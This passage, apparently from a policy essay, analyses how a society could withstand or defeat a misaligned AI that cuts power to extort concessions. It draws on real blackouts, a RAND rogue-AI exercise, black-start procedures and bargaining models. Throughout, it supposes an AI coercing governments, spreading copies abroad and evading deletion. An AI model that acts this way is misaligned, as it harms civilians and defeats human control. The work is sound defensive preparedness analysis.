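These experiments measured what people said they would accept, and most participants were safe when they answered. The Ukrainians were a partial exception because they answered during a war in which many had already suffered. Their actions fit their answers reasonably well. Civil War Paths reports that large numbers of civilians volunteered for the country's defence forces. But even they were asked to choose a strategy for their president, which is easier than deciding each morning whether to stay in an unheated flat.

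Most of these surveys questioned ordinary citizens, but ministers would decide whether to concede. Kertzer (2022) analyzed 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that scholars tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. The public's answers are therefore probably some guide to how ministers would react. But ministers would also have private information about the repairs and be responsible for every death that followed a refusal, and either could lead them away from what voters wanted.

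### When would people bear more than expected?

People are likely to endure more than outsiders expect when they believe an enemy is deliberately causing the hardship and the demand threatens something they refuse to trade away. The experiments support both conditions fairly well. There is less evidence that sharing the hardship would help, but visible unfairness could plausibly reduce public support, and a government can lessen that unfairness by sending fuel to the worst-affected places.

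People also need to believe that holding out will achieve something. At the end of 2024, 88 per cent of Ukrainians still believed their country would win, down from 97 per cent at the start of the invasion, according to a poll that Dill and colleagues cite. Every strategy in the Ukrainian experiments came with a likely outcome, so participants who accepted terrible losses knew what they would probably get in return. None of them had to choose between conceding and enduring an outage that might never end.

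The claim that people would quickly give in is therefore weakest when an AI publicly demands control of a government while engineers reconnect one region after another. It is much stronger when the AI privately asks for something small, the public thinks the blackout is an accident, and only the AI knows how to restore the power.

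## Could a society use the outage, or impose one, to disarm the AI?

People may not need the AI's help to get the power back. Engineers can work switches by hand and restart a dead grid from a few power stations, and each district they reconnect leaves the AI with less to offer. A government could also shut down networks or data centres itself to disarm the AI, but that is much less likely to work if the AI has copies in many countries.

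### Running a grid by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. SANS, an American cybersecurity training organisation, reported two weeks later that staff had gone to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual operation, and closed the circuit breakers. Every customer had power again within three to six hours, although the attackers had wiped some of the control computers to slow the repair.

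Switching to manual also weakened the attackers' control of the grid, because control-room computers can't open a breaker that has to be operated by hand on site. An AI in the same position would have nothing left to bargain with unless it had another way to cut the power.

This is encouraging, but the outage was small. The rest of Ukraine's grid still had power, so operators didn't have to restart the whole grid from nothing. The attackers were people and hit three companies. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage of experts that has limited such attacks, so an AI might hit many more companies at once and keep working against the repair crews. SANS warns that utilities relying more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

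Manual operation also takes many trained people. Keeping two workers at a substation around the clock requires about eight staff on 40-hour weeks, so a country with 1,000 important substations would need more than 8,000. The Ukrainian companies managed for a while, but CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert first issued two months after the attack, reported that all three were still working under "constrained operations".

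### Restarting a whole country

Restarting a national grid is harder because most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. In a process called a black start, engineers begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric plants that need only a battery or a small diesel generator. The first station sends power along a line to a larger one, and engineers connect some customers on the way to keep supply and demand in balance. This creates a small working grid, called an "island". Engineers then synchronise neighbouring islands and join them.

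Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after the April 2025 blackout, when both countries' mainland grids went down completely at 12:33. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than twenty years. Power from France reached the first Spanish substation ten minutes after the collapse, according to Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that Spain had eight electrical islands running by 15:30, although some black starts failed at the first attempt and some lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's main transmission grid was back shortly after midnight, and Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand by 07:00 the next morning.

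Other national blackouts have lasted from less than a day to about a week:

| Blackout | Time until nearly everyone had power again |
|---|---|
| Italy, September 2003 | About 18 hours |
| Spain, April 2025 | About 18 hours |
| Cuba, October 2024 | About 4 days |
| Venezuela, March 2019 | About a week |

Cuba and Venezuela had old, badly maintained grids that collapsed again while engineers were restarting them. Venezuela's government blamed an American cyberattack, but outside experts mostly blamed years of neglect.

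A grid in good condition can therefore restart within a day, before most of the deaths described earlier would occur. But Spain's equipment was intact, France and Morocco could send it power, and nobody was trying to stop its engineers. If an AI still had access to the grid's controls, engineers would have to disconnect or replace those controls before a restart could last, and nobody has timed a national restart under those conditions. If the AI had destroyed large transformers, repairs could take months, but the AI couldn't promise to restore power quickly either.

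### Rebuilding the computers

Some companies have rebuilt their computer systems quickly. In June 2017, destructive malware spread through the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, working by hand in the meantime, and that business volume had fallen by only 20 per cent. Maersk was also lucky, because a crucial set of records survived only in its Ghana office, which a power cut had taken offline before the malware arrived, as Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired*.

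After a ransomware attack in 2019, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro refused to pay the ransom and switched many of its plants to manual operation. The attack cost it tens of millions of dollars.

Both companies knew roughly when the trouble had started, so they could trust older backups. A government might not know how long a misaligned AI had been inside the system, and would need copies stored offline since before the AI could have altered them. It would also have to rebuild computers at many companies while phones and deliveries were failing. Ten days is therefore optimistic for a country, but people would start to benefit before the government had rebuilt everything.

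### What partial repairs do to the death toll

In the earlier example, reserves run out in a country of 50 million people and 59,040 people die in 60 days. From day 15, 1,200 people die each day who would normally have lived. Suppose engineers restore 10 per cent of normal supply by day 15 and another 10 per cent every week after that.

We assume that if the government shares this power evenly, each 10 per cent prevents a tenth of the 1,200 deaths. If it sends power first to hospitals, waterworks and dialysis centres, we assume that each 10 per cent halves the remaining deaths. Both figures are invented, but rationing by need should save more lives than sharing evenly.

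| Repairs | Deaths on day 15 | Deaths on day 29 | Deaths on day 43 | Total by day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 59,040 |
| 10% a week, shared evenly | 1,080 | 840 | 600 | 38,040 |
| 10% a week, greatest need first | 600 | 150 | 38 | About 12,100 |

Suppose this society would accept 20,000 deaths before conceding. Without repairs, it reaches that limit on day 28. Sharing the power evenly delays this by only three days. If it sends the power where the need is greatest, deaths level off at about 12,200, below the limit.

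Until now, only the AI could have unlimited endurance, because only its daily loss could be close to zero. Here, the people's daily loss also falls towards zero, while most of the country is still without electricity. But people would still be cold and poor, and the economy would be in ruins, so deaths aren't the only loss that could make a government concede.

Repairs also weaken the AI's threat. In the earlier model of critical risk, people lost 10 if they defied the AI and it carried out its threat. If repairs cut that loss to 5, the critical risk for a demand that would make people lose 1 rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and people should refuse a demand that would make them lose 6 even if punishment is certain. An AI that expects the repairs has reason to press its demand early or settle for less.

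### What officials wanted to switch off

The best available evidence on whether officials would think of shutting systems down themselves is the RAND exercise mentioned earlier, in which uncontrolled AI agents attack infrastructure around the world. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, the first attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles by interfering with vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. A week later, the agents have started taking control of factories.

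The published count is 50 participants, including seven current or former "principals", the most senior government officials. Most participants in the third run were junior analysts, and none were principals.

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down suspect machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable or where they all were. Private companies, some of them abroad, would have to help. Some participants thought each machine would need a built-in physical off-switch, since the AI might have compromised the software. In the two runs that discussed how to install such switches, participants also worried about security and civil rights.

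Participants also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect society, which is sensible because a badly chosen shutdown could kill more people than the attack had. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that required a forceful response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China to lock down networks. Some steps made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

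Because the AI made no demands, the exercise doesn't test whether officials would concede. Each run lasted only two hours, so nobody had to defend a shutdown that had lasted a month. The exercise does suggest that officials facing such an attack would look for something to switch off before they considered enduring the attack.

### Outages that governments choose

Governments already impose hardship on their own people to prevent something they consider worse. In October 2019, state rules allowed the Californian utility PG&E to cut off power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, some of them for several days, so that strong winds wouldn't bring down live power lines and start fires. Michael Wara, a climate policy expert at Stanford University, estimated that the cost could reach about $2.5 billion. People were furious, but Californian utilities have continued to use these shutoffs.

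Pandemic closures lasted much longer. China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, for 76 days in 2020. Britain's economy shrank by about a quarter between February and April that year, although the closures caused only part of such losses. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring American areas with different rules and found that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of a 60 per cent fall in visits to businesses. Most people stayed away because they feared the virus.

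Some governments have also cut off the internet. Egypt's did so for five days during the protests of early 2011, and the OECD put the direct cost at $90 million or more. Iran's government imposed a near-total shutdown on 8 January 2026, also during mass protests, and most people stayed offline for weeks. Published estimates put the cost at tens of millions of dollars a day, or less than a dollar per person. Such estimates mostly count lost business and leave out the distress of people who couldn't find out whether their relatives were alive.

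These cases are reasonable evidence that governments will order costly shutdowns, but weaker evidence that a society would willingly endure one to fight an AI. Californians knew the wind would drop within days. The governments of Egypt and Iran were trying to stay in power, and many of the people they disconnected were their opponents. None of these measures cut off electricity, water and communications together for weeks.

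A self-imposed outage has one large advantage over one caused by an AI because the government controls when it ends. The government can warn hospitals first, keep the water running and end the outage if the harm becomes too great, and it doesn't have to trust anyone's promise to restore the supply.

Ordering an outage could also show the AI that the government is serious. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in three chance that the government will never concede. If a government that would never concede would shut down its own networks 80 per cent of the time, and any other government only 20 per cent of the time, a shutdown should raise the AI's estimate to two in three. In the earlier war-of-attrition example, where the AI had a 5 per cent chance of never conceding, the AI would then have a 62 per cent chance of conceding at once.

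But the shutdown also hurts people. If it raised their daily loss from 5 to 7 per cent of the value of what they are defending, the AI would have only a 15 per cent chance of conceding at once. That is still better for people than before the shutdown, when they were the side that might concede at once.

### What if the AI is everywhere?

A distributed AI might outlast these measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that has spread worldwide, can survive without human maintenance, and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. He considers three last resorts: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down.

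Vermeer finds that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He says the nuclear option must harm the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it harms humanity's efforts to survive. It would be very hard to establish that an attack met this condition. The attack could wreck the power grids that people need while the AI recovered from backups, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack on them. He considers AI tools more promising, but nobody has built them, and a tool powerful enough to beat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

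His condition is a useful test for any self-imposed outage. A global internet shutdown would do poorly on that test, since modern societies depend on the internet for payments, public safety and much else, while a capable AI might find other ways to communicate. Vermeer also points out that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete it, and coordinate this without the internet.

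Such a trade is worthwhile only if it improves the search enough. Suppose that each day people lose 5 per cent of the value of what they are defending and have a 2 per cent chance of removing the AI. On average, the search then takes 50 days and they lose 250 per cent of that value, so they would do better to concede. A network shutdown raises their daily loss to 7 per cent. If it also raises their daily chance of success to 8 per cent, the search takes 12.5 days on average and they lose 87.5 per cent, which is less than they would lose by conceding.

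But if most of the AI's copies are abroad, the daily chance might rise only to 2.5 per cent. The average cost would then be 280 per cent, and people would have been better off leaving the networks on.

Suspended copies of a widely copied AI could still be there when the networks came back, which is a serious objection to trying to delete it with a shutdown. Pandemic closures had a similar weakness, since infections could return when the closures ended. Closures were most useful where they bought time for something else, such as vaccines.

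To end the hostage crisis, however, people only have to get the AI out of the controls of one country's grid and keep it out, not delete every copy. Copies on foreign servers would not help it if workers were closing the breakers by hand and engineers had replaced the control computers. A short, local shutdown that gave them time to do this could therefore be more useful than a global one. Vermeer's findings don't count against a local shutdown, because he deliberately left local measures out of his study. He suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would be better than the nuclear option if people could identify the targets.

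The AI could still attack something else afterwards. It might also have spread so far through the grid that crews couldn't tell which equipment to trust. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. They also warn that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A government that waits until it is certain may act too late for a small shutdown to be enough.

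### Preparing before a crisis

The most useful preparations are fairly ordinary, and include training power company staff to run substations by hand and storing more fuel at hospitals. CISA recommends that operators practise running or shutting down their systems safely on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them. That advice was a response to human attackers, but it would apply equally well to an attack by a misaligned AI.

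Black starts also need practice, as the failed attempts in 2025 showed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) includes recommendations on black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. Digital Substation, a trade publication, argues for compulsory tests every three years, or whenever a plant's voltage controls or protection systems change significantly.

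In the example country, modest extra stores of fuel, water and medicine could delay the worst phase by one week, from day 15 to day 22. Even without repairs, that delay would prevent about 6,000 deaths by day 60, and it would give engineers another week before the death toll began to rise steeply.

All this costs money, and a hostage crisis may never happen, but Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives another reason to pay for it. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and argues that countries that withstand them well could overtake countries that developed advanced AI first. He also thinks households, companies and local governments can contribute, as they did to civil defence in the past. A hospital that can run for two weeks without deliveries would also cope better with a storm or an accidental blackout.
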